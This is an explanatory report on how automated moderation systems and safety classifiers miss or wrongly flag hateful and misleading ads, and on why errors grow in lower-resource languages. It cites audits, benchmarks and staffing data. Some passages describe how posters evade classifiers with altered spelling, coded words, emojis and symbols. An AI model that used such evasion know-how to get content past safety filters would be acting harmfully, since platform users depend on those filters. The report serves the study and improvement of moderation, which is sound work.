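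The ambiguity remains because someone has to decide whether to give the model the short published rule or the longer guidelines. The model would have to infer from the published rule whether sleeplessness is a health problem. Under the longer guidelines, it would probably approve the tea ad because they require the ad to name the problem. The decision would flip at the same step as before, though the cause would be easier to find.

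Neumann and Turk point out that the platform's policy may be only one layer of a model's instructions. The model's developer can set instructions that take priority over the platform's, and the platform may not know what they contain. Palla and colleagues worry that policy writers will start to favour rules that models can apply easily over rules that express what the platform wants. For instance, a ban on naming diseases is easier to automate than a ban on misleading people about their health.

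Some researchers would replace the policy text with past decisions. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a library of labelled precedents, which a platform updates when its policy changes. Majumdar and colleagues tried a simpler version, giving models examples of posts that Bluesky had moderated. Gemini 3.5 did about as well with the examples (0.59) as with the written policy (0.60), at nearly three times the cost. Precedents may clarify a vague term better than a definition can, but the people who made the earlier decisions may not have followed the rule.

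Supplying the policy directly largely solves the problem of outdated labels and makes narrow guidelines easier to spot. It does little to clarify terms that the policy writers never defined, and it adds a new source of error because the model is sensitive to wording. That sensitivity seems the most likely of these problems to fade, given the results for GPT-5.6.

### Telling a policy fault from a model fault

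An auditor who finds a wrong decision can start investigating it without using the model. They first ask several informed readers to judge the ad by the published rule, and then by the operational guidelines. They then compare the readers' answers with the training labels for similar ads.

| What the auditor finds | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Careful readers disagree about the published rule | The policy is vague |
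| They reject the ad under the published rule but approve it under the guidelines | The guidelines are too narrow |
| They reject it under both, but similar ads have "allowed" labels | The labels are wrong or out of date |
| They reject it under both and the labels agree, but the classifier gives it a low score | The model is at fault |

The original tea ad belongs in the second row. Retraining the classifier would not have helped, because its decision matched the guidelines.

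When a language model applies the policy directly, the auditor can separate the facts from the rule. Song and colleagues built their test this way. They recorded what each image contained, such as a weapon or a medical setting, then used a fixed procedure to derive the verdict under each policy. For the tea ad, the auditor could ask the model whether the text describes sleeplessness and whether it promises relief. If the model answers no to either question, it has got the facts wrong. If it answers yes to both but still approves the ad under the revised guidelines, it has failed to apply the rule.

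The auditor can then edit the policy. Rewording it without changing its meaning should not change the verdict, while deleting the rule on health claims should turn a rejection into an approval. The auditor should also run the unedited prompt several times, because if 3 verdicts in 100 change between identical runs and 12 change after a rewording, only about 9 are due to the wording.

A clearer rule sometimes fixes the mistake even when the original policy was not at fault. If careful readers also found the original wording confusing, the policy needed rewriting. If they all understood it, the fault lay with the model, and the new wording is a workaround. Palla and colleagues warn that the two causes can interact so closely that nobody can assign blame with confidence. They recommend keeping a dated record of every change to the prompt and the reason for it, so that an auditor can at least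 see which edit came before a change in decisions.

The model's explanation is less reliable than it appears. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning may not reflect the developer's policy. When Chance and Chang tested models with definitions of reclaimed and abusive language, the models' explanations repeated words from both definitions, whatever the verdict.

Most outside researchers can't see the guidelines, labels or prompts, but they can change the ads they submit. They could resubmit Ekō's five rejected ads without the references to parties, democracy and climate, leaving the hateful statements unchanged. If Meta rejected the edited ads for hate speech, that would be good evidence that it was enforcing the right rule. If Meta approved them, its hate speech check would have missed them, and researchers would need Meta's internal records to find out whether the guidelines, the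 labels or the model was responsible.

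## Which kinds of wording and imagery do classifiers miss?

Even when the policy is clear and the labels are right, a classifier can give a violating ad a low score because the ad's wording lacks the features it learned to associate with violations in its training examples. These features include slurs, threats and the names of groups that people often attack. A harmless post can also contain several of them.

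HateXplain, a public collection of labelled posts, includes a set of sentences containing neutral words for marginalised groups. Annotators had marked 85% of these sentences as hate speech, and 97% of those that mentioned Muslims. A classifier trained on these posts can match the labels well by treating the word "Muslim" as evidence of hate. It will then tend to flag a post about a Muslim wedding and to pass an insult that refers to Muslims only indirectly.

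### Five commercial services

These figures come from *Lost in Moderation* (2025), for which Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. A website sends such a service a text, gets back scores for categories such as hate or insult, and decides what to do with them. The five were Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw. Facebook's own classifiers may behave differently.

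The texts came from four public datasets, each roughly half hateful. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit hate. SBIC and ToxiGen, which is partly machine-written, focus on implicit hate speech. This kind of speech conveys contempt through stereotypes, sarcasm or metaphor, without slurs or threats. One ToxiGen sentence ties people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin without mentioning a race.

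In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of hateful texts the service missed, and the second is the share of harmless texts it wrongly flagged.

| Service | ToxiGen (implicit) | SBIC (implicit) | Civil Comments (explicit) | HateXplain (explicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52% / 7% | 25% / 13% | 8% / 8% | 20% / 44% |
| Google | 36% / 39% | 22% / 50% | 2% / 58% | 4% / 77% |
| Microsoft | 64% / 16% | 42% / 32% | 28% / 20% | 10% / 61% |
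| OpenAI | 33% or 54% / 6% | 53% / 9% | 26% / 17% | 9% / 41% |
| Perspective | 75% / 1% | 55% / 22% | 21% / 3% | 21% / 42% |

OpenAI has two miss rates for ToxiGen because the published rate of 33% is inconsistent with the published accuracy of 70%, which implies a miss rate of about 54%. With either rate, all five services missed a larger share of the hate speech in both implicit datasets than in either explicit one.

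Google's low miss rates are less impressive because it also flagged so much harmless text. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people (200 hateful and 200 harmless), including at least 185 of the harmless ones.

Jigsaw reports near-perfect results for Perspective on its own test data. Hartmann and colleagues found similarly strong results on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw also published, but much weaker ones on the other three datasets.

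For individual groups, the audit mainly reports AUC, a measure that does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would achieve 50%. These are the results for ToxiGen, where each group's test mixed sentences about that group with a random sample of the rest:

| Group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
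|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 80% | 75% | 65% | 86% | 85% |
| Black | 68% | 66% | 66% | 87% | 75% |
| Disabled | 80% | 41% | 68% | 93% | 82% |
| Female | 86% | 76% | 71% | 82% | 90% |
| Jewish | 77% | 49% | 64% | 86% | 81% |
| Latino | 71% | 73% | 57% | 86% | 72% |
| LGBTQIA+ | 69% | 57% | 49% | 86% | 73% |
| Muslim | 75% | 50% | 61% | 85% | 86% |

Microsoft's scores did not help separate hateful from harmless sentences about LGBTQIA+ people, and Google's were worse than guessing for sentences about disabled people. OpenAI's service ranked sentences well for every group but still missed at least a third of the hate in this dataset. Much of the hate it missed must have scored higher than most harmless text, so the model at least partly recognized the wording as hateful.

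### Swapping one word

A service might do badly on one group simply because the dataset has harder sentences about that group. To rule this out, Hartmann and colleagues changed only the word for the group and compared the scores. Averaged over the five services, "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36 and "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42:

effect of the swap = 0.36 − 0.42 = −0.06

A negative number means the service treated the minority group's name as more hateful. The researchers used 34 pairs of words in about 25,700 pairs of very simple sentences and 9,190 pairs adapted from HateXplain.

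LGBTQIA+ terms had the most consistent effect, raising the score in every service and both sets of sentences. The average for "gay" was −0.24. With an effect of that size, a harmless sentence that scored 0.40 with "straight" would score 0.64 with "gay", enough to cross a threshold of 0.50. Words for Asian and Latino people had little effect or lowered the score, perhaps because the training data contained too few hateful examples about these groups. "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21, against 0.33 for "Being White is fun".

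Swapping group names changed scores more in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, whose scores were often already near the maximum. Amazon's service, for instance, scored harmless sentences much higher when they mentioned Muslims or Jews, but this difference disappeared in hateful sentences. Relying on group names therefore causes many wrongful flags and barely helps catch explicit hate.

The researchers also hid words in misclassified sentences to measure how much each contributed to the score. Words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" helped hateful sentences get through, while "gay", "Muslim" and "Jews" helped get harmless ones flagged.

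Two of the researchers then read 1,086 of the misses and 928 of the wrongful flags. They attributed 19% to 28% of each service's misses to implicit hate, and another 8% to 15% to an unfamiliar way of referring to the group. They disagreed with the dataset's label for 7% to 12% of the misses and were unsure about 12% to 18%, so the true miss rates are probably somewhat lower than those in the table.

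For each service, 6% to 9% of wrongful flags were on counter-speech, meaning posts that oppose hate, often by quoting it. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI also wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs. The sample contained no such cases for Google or Perspective, but Perspective had done badly on reclaimed slurs in an earlier test. A platform that raised its flagging threshold to spare these posts would miss even more implicit hate.

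Systems can also differ in which part of a sentence affects the score most. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems over 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups, including compliments. Mistral's moderation service scored compliments about white nationalists above 0.99 for hate, while OpenAI's scored them 0.02. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored compliments that used a slur for Black people between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's service scored them between 0.02 and 0.14.

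Fasching and Lelkes conclude that Mistral's service relies heavily on the group's name, while OpenAI's relies heavily on the tone of the whole sentence. A classifier that relies on tone will handle reclaimed slurs better but is more likely to miss contempt expressed in friendly wording. Newer models have since replaced several of these systems.

### Tests that isolate one ability

A functional test checks one ability with short examples whose correct answers are clear. To test whether a classifier handles negation, for instance, researchers might give it "No Muslim deserves to die", which names a group and mentions violence but rejects the violence.

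*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 29 such tests for English, with 3,728 examples in all. The researchers chose which abilities to test after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people who worked on online hate at charities and campaign groups. Eighteen tests contain hate, and the other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble it, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". Five annotators checked each example, and their agreement was very high (kappa = 0.93).

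The table shows how often two commercial classifiers were right in December 2020 and January 2021. One of them, SiftNinja, was a product of the moderation company Two Hat.

| Test | Right answer | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat against a group | Hateful | 100% | 5% |
| Implicit insult | Hateful | 85% | 0% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Not hateful | 4% | 96% |
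| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | Not hateful | 16% | 80% |
| Reclaimed slurs | Not hateful | 28% | 19% |

Perspective caught nearly all the openly hateful sentences but also flagged most sentences that rejected or condemned hate. SiftNinja passed almost everything, so its good results on negation are weak evidence of how well it processes language.

Perspective caught all 133 direct threats well over a year before Facebook approved test advertisements containing plainly worded English hate speech in Kenya. An off-the-shelf classifier could therefore recognise wording of this kind, provided that the review system extracted any text from the ads' images. This makes difficult wording a poor explanation for the approvals. A weak classifier is still a possible explanation, because SiftNinja, another commercial product, missed nearly all such threats.

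Language models have since become much better at these tests. In September 2026, Wang and Song ran HateCheck on four current models from Chinese companies (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, 2026). The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless examples, was 95% to 97%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash still wrongly flagged 27 (16%) of the 173 sentences that quoted hate to condemn it, compared with 84% for Perspective in 2020.

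High overall scores can hide a weakness that affects one group. HateCheck repeats many sentences for seven groups, changing only the name, so Wang and Song could compare miss rates on otherwise identical sentences:

excess miss rate for women = miss rate for women − average miss rate for the other six groups

This was 8.3 percentage points for Tencent's Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech but passed the same sentence about women, describing it as "personal dislike". It gave similar explanations for 22 of the 30 sentences that it missed about women but caught about other groups. These explanations may not reveal how the model reached its verdicts, but the difference in verdicts doesn't depend on them. One of the older models that Röttger and colleagues tested also did much worse on sentences about women than on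 those about other groups.

Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gaps shrank only to 6.7 and 2.6 points, a change small enough to be chance. The definition doesn't list immigration status, and Hy4 missed 13 sentences about immigrants that it had caught before.

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, found more benefit from detailed definitions, which helped three smaller, older models with distinctions such as implicit hate, though not consistently across models and datasets.

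HateCheck has been public since 2020, so newer models may have been trained on its examples. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test rules out a particular weakness without proving that a model is strong in general. HateCheck's examples average nine words and need no context, whereas an ad may depend on a picture, a link or last week's news. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) applies the same approach to low-resource languages of Southeast Asia.

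### Pictures and words together

HateCheck contains no images, but most of the test advertisements had them, and a picture can change what a sentence means. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) gives the mild example of the phrase "love the way you smell today" beside a photograph of a skunk, which are offensive only in combination.

Suppose a platform scores the text and the picture separately, then adds the two scores. Here are four possible posts:

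| | Picture of a rose | Picture of a skunk |
|---|---|---|
| "You smell just like this" | Compliment | Insult |
| "You smell nothing like this" | Insult | Compliment |

The two insults use each picture once and each sentence once, and so do the two compliments. The insults' scores therefore have the same total as the compliments' scores, so both insults can't score above a threshold while both compliments score below it, however good the separate models are. The platform needs a model that considers the picture and sentence together.

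The Hateful Memes Challenge, a benchmark from 2020, includes hateful memes paired with harmless versions, which its designers made by changing either the picture or the text. According to *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025), models using only text or only images did substantially worse on the benchmark than models using both.

Processing images and text together is not enough if the model combines them poorly. Guo, Zhang and Zeng (2026) report in *GatedCLIP* that CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, had an AUC of 49% on the same benchmark, which is no better than guessing. When they added a small component that adjusts how much weight the picture and the text get in each case, the AUC rose to 66%. Stronger systems exist, but *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that models built to process images and text together still tend to ignore context and irony. They also gave too much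 weight to keywords, missed coded hate, and sometimes gave the right verdict for the wrong reason.

Understanding some images also requires knowledge that neither the picture nor the text supplies. A model could describe the fox, the river and the tax warning in the Hungarian cartoon perfectly and still miss the reference to the Tisza party. *Learn Before You Judge* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model background knowledge about memes before training it to detect hate. The method achieved the best results to date on three public benchmarks, which suggests that missing knowledge causes some of the errors.

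The Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews some of Meta's decisions, has considered several hateful images that Meta first left up. Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Negative stereotypes of African Americans* (2024) describes one showing cartoon Black people robbing a burning shop named "Loot". The shop's name is an ordinary word, and the racism comes from depicting the thieves as Black. Meta reversed its decision after learning of the appeal.

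In another case, an Instagram meme used a character from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants* to present falsehoods about the Holocaust as facts. According to Engadget's *Meta’s Oversight Board raises concerns over automated moderation of hate speech*, users reported the meme six times and Meta automatically rejected an appeal. A reader with a basic knowledge of history would have recognised the denial. These cases show what kinds of image can get through, but not how often, because the Oversight Board selects its cases.

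### Deliberate disguise

People who expect a classifier to check their posts may alter spellings, use coded words or replace words with symbols. Readers can usually read altered spellings because they recognise a word from its general shape, its sound and the rest of the sentence. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A small change in spelling can split one familiar token into several fragments that seldom appeared in the training examples of violations.

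HateCheck includes five tests of altered spelling. In its published results, Perspective caught about 95% of the hateful examples in ordinary spelling and 76% of those in altered spelling across the five tests. A classifier that Röttger and colleagues had trained on labelled tweets dropped from 83% to 57%. The human annotators had little difficulty with either kind of spelling.

Altered spelling seems to be a smaller problem for current language models. Nine of the 32 sentences about women that Hy4 missed had altered spelling, but the model caught the same altered sentences when they were about other groups, so the spelling can't have been the main obstacle. In the audit of commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues attributed at most 3% of any service's misses to spelling. Their datasets were not collections of disguised posts, so spelling could account for a much larger share of misses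 when people are trying to avoid detection.

Coded words keep their normal spelling but take on a hidden meaning. A classifier is unlikely to score them highly unless its training included that meaning. People outside the group that uses the code may miss it too, so the assumption that a human reviewer would have done better is weakest here.

General hints can help language models with coded language. *Cracking the Code* (2025) reports that describing the types of coding people use consistently improved detection of implicit hate in Chinese and English. *IYKYK* (2025) cites earlier work on a glossary of 300 antisemitic coded terms. In that work, a model explained the terms' hidden meanings better when the prompt defined "coded term".

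Classifiers can also miss hateful meaning in symbols such as emojis. The Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* (February 2026) overturned Meta's decisions to leave up two posts that used emojis to express hate towards Black people. One case came from Brazil, and the other involved Ireland, the United States and Zimbabwe. The Board asked Meta to keep its training data up to date and appropriate to each region. Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* commits the company to auditing that data for the use of emojis.

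Adding known disguises to the training data helps most against disguises that resemble them. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, trained an older language model, BERT, on some of the HateCheck tests and evaluated it on others. When they left out a single test, the model still improved on it, apparently because it had learned from related tests. When they left out a whole family of tests, such as the tests on altered spelling, the model did not improve on that family. It also became worse at detecting hate in ordinary tweets.

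One of the model's new mistakes after the extra training was a harmless tweet with unusual spacing, asking for a scholarship. The probability it gave that the tweet was harmless fell from 98% to about 1%. Every example of altered spelling in HateCheck is hateful, so the model had probably learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of hate. Including harmless posts with the same kind of spelling might have prevented this.

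Larger models may generalise better from one disguise to another than BERT did. But when a platform blocks one disguise, the people using it have a reason to invent another, and the new one will be missing from the training data until someone recognises it and labels examples.

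## Are violations missed more often in languages with less data, and why?

Before Ireland's general election in November 2024, Global Witness submitted 14 false ads about voting to TikTok, each in an English and an Irish version. TikTok approved three of the English ads and eight of the Irish ones, according to RTÉ's *TikTok approved Irish election disinformation ads*. Irish is a low-resource language, meaning it has little digital text or labelled data for training and testing models.

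This is the clearest difference between two languages in the test-advertisement audits, and the same claims appeared in both. But 28 ads are not many. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if language made no difference and the 11 approvals fell at random:

p = 2 × (680 + 26,180 + 340,340 + 2,042,040) ÷ 40,116,600 = 0.12

The numbers in brackets count the ways the English ads could get none, one, two or three of the approvals. The divisor counts every way to split 28 ads into two groups of 14, and the 2 adds the equally uneven splits in the other direction. A gap this large would occur by chance about one time in eight, and researchers usually look for less than one in twenty.

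Fisher's test treats the 28 ads as unrelated, although each English ad had an Irish counterpart. A paired test counts only the claims that passed in one language and failed in the other. The result is strongest if the three claims that passed in English also passed in Irish. Five claims would then have passed only in Irish, which gives p = 2 × (½)⁵ = 0.0625. If no claim passed in both languages, p rises to 0.23. The gap is therefore suggestive, but even the most favourable pairing doesn't establish it. With twice as many ads and the same proportions, Fisher's test would have given a p of about 0.01.

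Euronews (2024) reported that the ads also used characters and symbols to get past automated moderation, so the test combined an uncommon language with unusual spelling. TikTok rejected six of the Irish ads even though it had no dedicated Irish-language moderators, according to its EU transparency report. Some of the false claims mentioned Facebook or Covid, which may have made them easier to detect because such names look the same in Irish and English.

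Other tests don't show a consistent advantage for English. In South Africa, the platforms passed nearly every ad in English, as they did in Zulu and Xhosa. In the US in 2022, the gap between English and Spanish reversed when the researchers repeated the midterm test, and Facebook later passed nine of ten death threats in English and six of ten in Spanish.

The South African result doesn't rule out a language gap in the underlying classifiers, because a system that passes almost everything in its best language has little room to do worse in another.

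### Hateful tweets in eight languages

Tonneau and colleagues made a larger comparison using real posts. In each of eight languages, they measured how many hateful tweets disappeared within five months and how well the best widely used classifier ranked them. Google's Perspective was the best such classifier in all eight.

| Language | Hateful tweets in a random sample of 30,000 | Gone after five months | Average precision | Compared with a random order |
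|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 20% | 0.31 | 50 times better |
| Turkish | 151 | 23% | 0.02 | 4 times |
| Spanish | 97 | 18% | 0.28 | 90 times |
| Arabic | 76 | 22% | 0.08 | 30 times |
| German | 74 | 16% | 0.12 | 50 times |
| English | 58 | 26% | 0.11 | 60 times |
| Indonesian | 37 | 24% | 0.08 | 60 times |
| Portuguese | 32 | 9% | 0.21 | 200 times |

Average precision is high when hateful tweets are ranked near the top. A random ranking would score roughly the share of tweets that are hateful. This share differs between languages, so the last column divides average precision by it, and the results are approximate.

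English had the highest removal rate and Portuguese the lowest, but in Portuguese only three of 32 tweets were removed. Tonneau and colleagues found no significant difference across the eight languages in how much hatefulness raised a tweet's chance of removal (p = 0.15). With so few hateful tweets per language, they could have missed a moderate difference.

A high removal rate in a language may reflect a lot of spam rather than careful moderation. Twitter suspended 12% of the Arabic users who had posted hate in the sample and 27% of those who had not. Spam and adult content probably explain much of the 27%, since Twitter removed both far more readily than hate.

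Perspective doesn't consistently perform better in languages with more data. English has the most, but the classifier was better at ranking hateful tweets in Spanish and Portuguese, even after adjusting for how common hate was. It did far worse in Turkish than in the other languages. All eight languages tested are large, so the study provides little evidence about languages such as Irish or Amharic.

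### How newer classifiers score

Developers now test safety classifiers in dozens of languages, mostly on messages to and from chatbots. Judging a message resembles judging an ad, but these tests don't directly measure any platform's review system.

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial services on RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of toxic and harmless prompts. All three had lower F1 scores outside English. Perspective fell from 97 to 82, OpenAI's moderation service from 88 to 74, and Google's from 90 to 83.

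The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) breaks down results on the same collection by language. It introduces a family of classifiers from the Chinese company Alibaba and compares them with older ones. These are some of the F1 scores, out of 100:

| Classifier | English | Spanish | Arabic | Indonesian | Average of 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 94 | 80 | 17 | 42 | 38 |
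| NemoGuard | 95 | 78 | 21 | 35 | 36 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50 | 48 | 47 | 51 | 46 |
| PolyGuard | 91 | 89 | 85 | 75 | 79 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92 | 89 | 88 | 75 | 84 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 75 | 77 | 44 | 55 | 44 |

WildGuard was trained on English examples and was nearly useless in Arabic. PolyGuard was trained partly on machine translations of those examples into Arabic and 15 other languages, and it scored 85 in Arabic. The two classifiers also started from different base models, so the translations may not explain the whole improvement. The result is still good evidence that a lack of training examples causes much of the gap, and that translated examples can close some of it.

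PolyGuard's training data did not include Indonesian, and the model scored only 75 in that language. Qwen3Guard did no better, so the Indonesian prompts may simply be harder. Llama Guard 3 scored almost equally poorly in every language.

The last two rows both come from Qwen3Guard, which sorts messages into safe, controversial and unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial messages as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. Moving from strict to loose lowered the English score by 17 points and the average for the 30 other languages by 40. The model apparently detected a problem in many of the harmful messages in those languages, but with less confidence. A platform that acts only on high-confidence results could therefore turn a modest difference between languages into a large one.

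African languages rarely appear in these tests. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, started from questions that 155 experts in six African countries had written to provoke unsafe answers from chatbots. GPT-5 wrote a short policy to fit each question, and other models wrote conversations in which a chatbot either followed or broke it. The researchers then translated the policies and conversations into ten African languages, and asked 15 models which conversations broke the rules. The table shows F1 scores for five of the models:

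| Model | Policy and conversation in English | English policy, African-language conversation | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98 | 83 | 81 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95 | 81 | 52 |
| PolyGuard | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50 | 45 | 38 |

Most models did worse when the conversation was in an African language, and many did worse still when the policy was too. With English policies, the models misjudged 19% of the Swahili conversations but 41% of those in Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo. Two multilingual classifiers, PolyGuard and CultureGuard, were exceptions and missed violations most often in English.

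Translation errors probably lowered the scores for translated policies. On an automatic quality scale of 0 to 100, the Igbo conversations averaged 92, but the Igbo policies averaged only 43. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded every pair in which either part scored 70 or less, but they had native speakers check samples in only four languages.

A weak classifier can also err in the other direction. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports both kinds of mistake for a small classifier whose developers trained it in 46 languages:

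| Language group | Harmful messages missed | Safe messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| Mainly European | 1.0% | 16.2% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 1.4% | 22.5% |
| Arabic script | 2.0% | 22.9% |
| Indic (South Asian) | 5.8% | 68.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 8.7% | 62.7% |

By these figures, HaloGuard missed more in English than in any other group. But when its developers checked a sample of the English misses, they judged 77% to be harmless messages mislabeled as harmful, such as a request for a joke about men. Correcting those labels lowered the English miss rate to 3.1%, below the uncorrected rates for Indic and Southeast Asian languages. It is uncertain whether the same check would lower those rates as much.

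HaloGuard's wrongful flags are harder to dismiss, because it flagged about two-thirds of the safe messages in the two weakest language groups. No platform could run an ad business with that many wrongful flags, so it would have to raise the threshold for those languages, and the classifier would then miss more violations. The platform's choice of threshold therefore partly determines whether a language gap appears as missed violations or wrongful removals.

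### Why less data leads to mistakes

The most direct cause is a shortage of labelled examples. Violations are rare, which makes the shortage worse. If 1% of Irish ads break a rule, someone who labels 1,000 random Irish ads will find about ten violations, far too few to teach a classifier the many ways of expressing a threat.

Adding only violating examples can make a classifier flag harmless text too. In an early version of HaloGuard, the developers translated the harmful messages but not the harmless ones. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of harm, and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

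Word structure can make the available examples less useful. In Swahili, *tutawafukuza* means "we will expel them", and *hatutawafukuza* means "we will not expel them". The prefix *ha-* reverses the meaning, and changing other parts of the word changes who does the expelling and when. A classifier whose tokenizer was trained mainly on English might split the second word into pieces like *hat*, *ut*, *aw*, *af*, *uk* and *uza*, which don't match the parts that carry the meaning. The classifier then needs more examples to learn that both words concern expulsion and that only one is a threat.

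More data may not be enough to fix this. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), a study of moderation in Tamil, Swahili, Arabic and Quechua, argues that systems designed around English handle word structure and mixed languages poorly even with more text. It also notes that companies rely heavily on captions, transcripts and subtitles to moderate videos. If speech recognition garbles a spoken threat in Quechua, the classifier works from the garbled text.

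#### Borrowing from English

Developers can partly make up for missing examples by relying on what a model has learned about English. A multilingual model tends to represent sentences with similar meanings in similar ways, whatever their language, so a classifier trained on English threats may also recognise an Irish one. How well this works depends on how well the model has learned Irish. HaloGuard's developers found that training on English alone produced a classifier that missed translated harmful messages much more often than English ones.

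A model can also handle a language well generally but fail on a particular message in that language, and an average score for the language will hide such failures. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tries to separate them from failures caused by a weak model, a difficult language or a message that is hard in any language.

Some systems instead translate everything into English and then classify the translation. That lets a platform use its best classifier, but the classifier can only detect what the translation preserves. HaloGuard's developers found that translation models tend to turn slang into clean, formal prose. Some models refused to translate harmful text, and one returned a refusal in Swahili that a filter for English refusals missed. If a platform's translation model refused to translate a threatening ad in this way, the classifier would score the refusal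 instead of the ad.

The quality checks can fail as well. When the developers used a second model to verify 30 Amharic translations of harmful messages, it rejected 29. Manual review and a separate automatic check found those translations accurate, so the developers switched off the verification for Amharic and some other African languages.

People may also judge a post differently when they read it in translation. For *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, researchers showed people objectionable and neutral posts in Mandarin and in English translation, and asked whether the posts broke Facebook's rules. English-speaking reviewers judged the harmfulness of the translated posts differently from native Mandarin speakers.

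A good translation can preserve whether a message is harmful. Kumar and colleagues had three people judge whether each English message and its translation were harmful. The majority verdicts almost always matched, with an average agreement (alpha) of 0.94 across 16 languages. But these messages were translated from English, while a platform needs to translate ads into English, including ones full of slang and deliberate misspellings.

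#### Dialects, mixed languages and local knowledge

A language's name can cover several different ways of writing. Many Moroccans write their spoken Arabic in Latin letters, use digits for sounds those letters lack, and switch to French mid-sentence. If a classifier were trained on formal Arabic news articles, its training data would lack much of this. HaloGuard's training data includes Modern Standard Arabic but no separate North African variety. Its Hindi translations use only the Devanagari script, not the mix of Hindi and English in Latin letters that many people type.

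The Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organisation in Washington, compared moderation in Maghrebi (North African) Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. The Social Science Research Council's summary of the comparison describes local researchers who have collected examples of particular dialects and labelled them with help from students and friends. Many of these researchers feel that technology companies ignore them. So useful data exists for some dialects, but the platforms haven't used it.

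Someone who knows the language but not the country may still label content wrongly. In the study by Tonneau and colleagues, one tweet that remained online called Rwanda's president a cockroach and a Tutsi, and talked of burying his soldiers. The propagandists of the 1994 genocide used the same word for Tutsi people, so a reader who knows this will recognise it as far more than an ordinary insult.

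The effect of missing local knowledge is harder to measure. In the English part of *UbuntuGuard*, models misjudged 6.5% of conversations about politics and government and 5.3% of those about education. Abdullahi and colleagues explain such differences by saying that politics depends more on local norms. That is plausible, but a gap of about one percentage point is small compared with the gaps between languages.

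### Too few reviewers

A language with few reviewers gets few new labels. The classifier then stays weak and leaves more uncertain cases for the same small team.

Platforms differ greatly in how they distribute reviewers. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (Tonneau and others, 2025) uses staffing figures that companies must publish under EU law, and compares them with estimates of how much people post in each language:

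relative allocation = (moderators ÷ content in the language) ÷ (English moderators ÷ English content)

Relative to the amount of content, languages spoken mainly in the Global South, such as Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, had on average 55% as many moderators as English on YouTube and 7.5% as many on X. If X had one moderator for every 10,000 English posts, it would have one for about every 133,000 posts in those languages.

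X's staffing was also uneven within Europe. The Media Leader reports that X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although Italian posts were 78 times as common. YouTube, by contrast, had proportionally more moderators for most of the languages it covered than for English.

The figures for Spanish and Portuguese may be somewhat too low. The EU requires companies to report the staff who moderate their service in the EU, so the count could leave out some moderators who handle only Latin American posts. But a very large number of moderators would have to be missing to account for X's 7.5%.

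X assigned few moderators to Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic because of decisions about spending, not a lack of data, since all three languages have plenty of digital text. In the simulation by Tonneau and colleagues, X's reported staff could meaningfully reduce exposure to hate in English, French and German, but left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese "effectively unmoderated". Weak classifiers also increased the number of moderators needed in some languages. Arabic needed at least ten times as many as German for a similar reduction, partly because of the volume of posts and partly because the classifier ranked them less well.

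Staffing may also affect whether software or a person makes the decision. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) examined the Google Play store's moderation decisions for December 2025. Software consistently made over 90% of the decisions on English and Italian content. For German, the share often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends, which suggests that the share depended partly on when German-speaking staff were working. The data can't show whether the weekend decisions were worse, and it doesn't include violations that nobody acted on.

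### What Meta's 98% figure means

In March 2026, Meta said that its newer AI systems could work in languages "spoken by 98% of people online", far beyond its earlier coverage of around 80 languages. The first figure counts people and the second counts languages, so they can't be compared directly. Meta could also include Irish speakers in the 98% even if its systems couldn't process Irish, because nearly all of them speak English too. Meta doesn't say how it counts bilingual people or how many languages the new systems cover.

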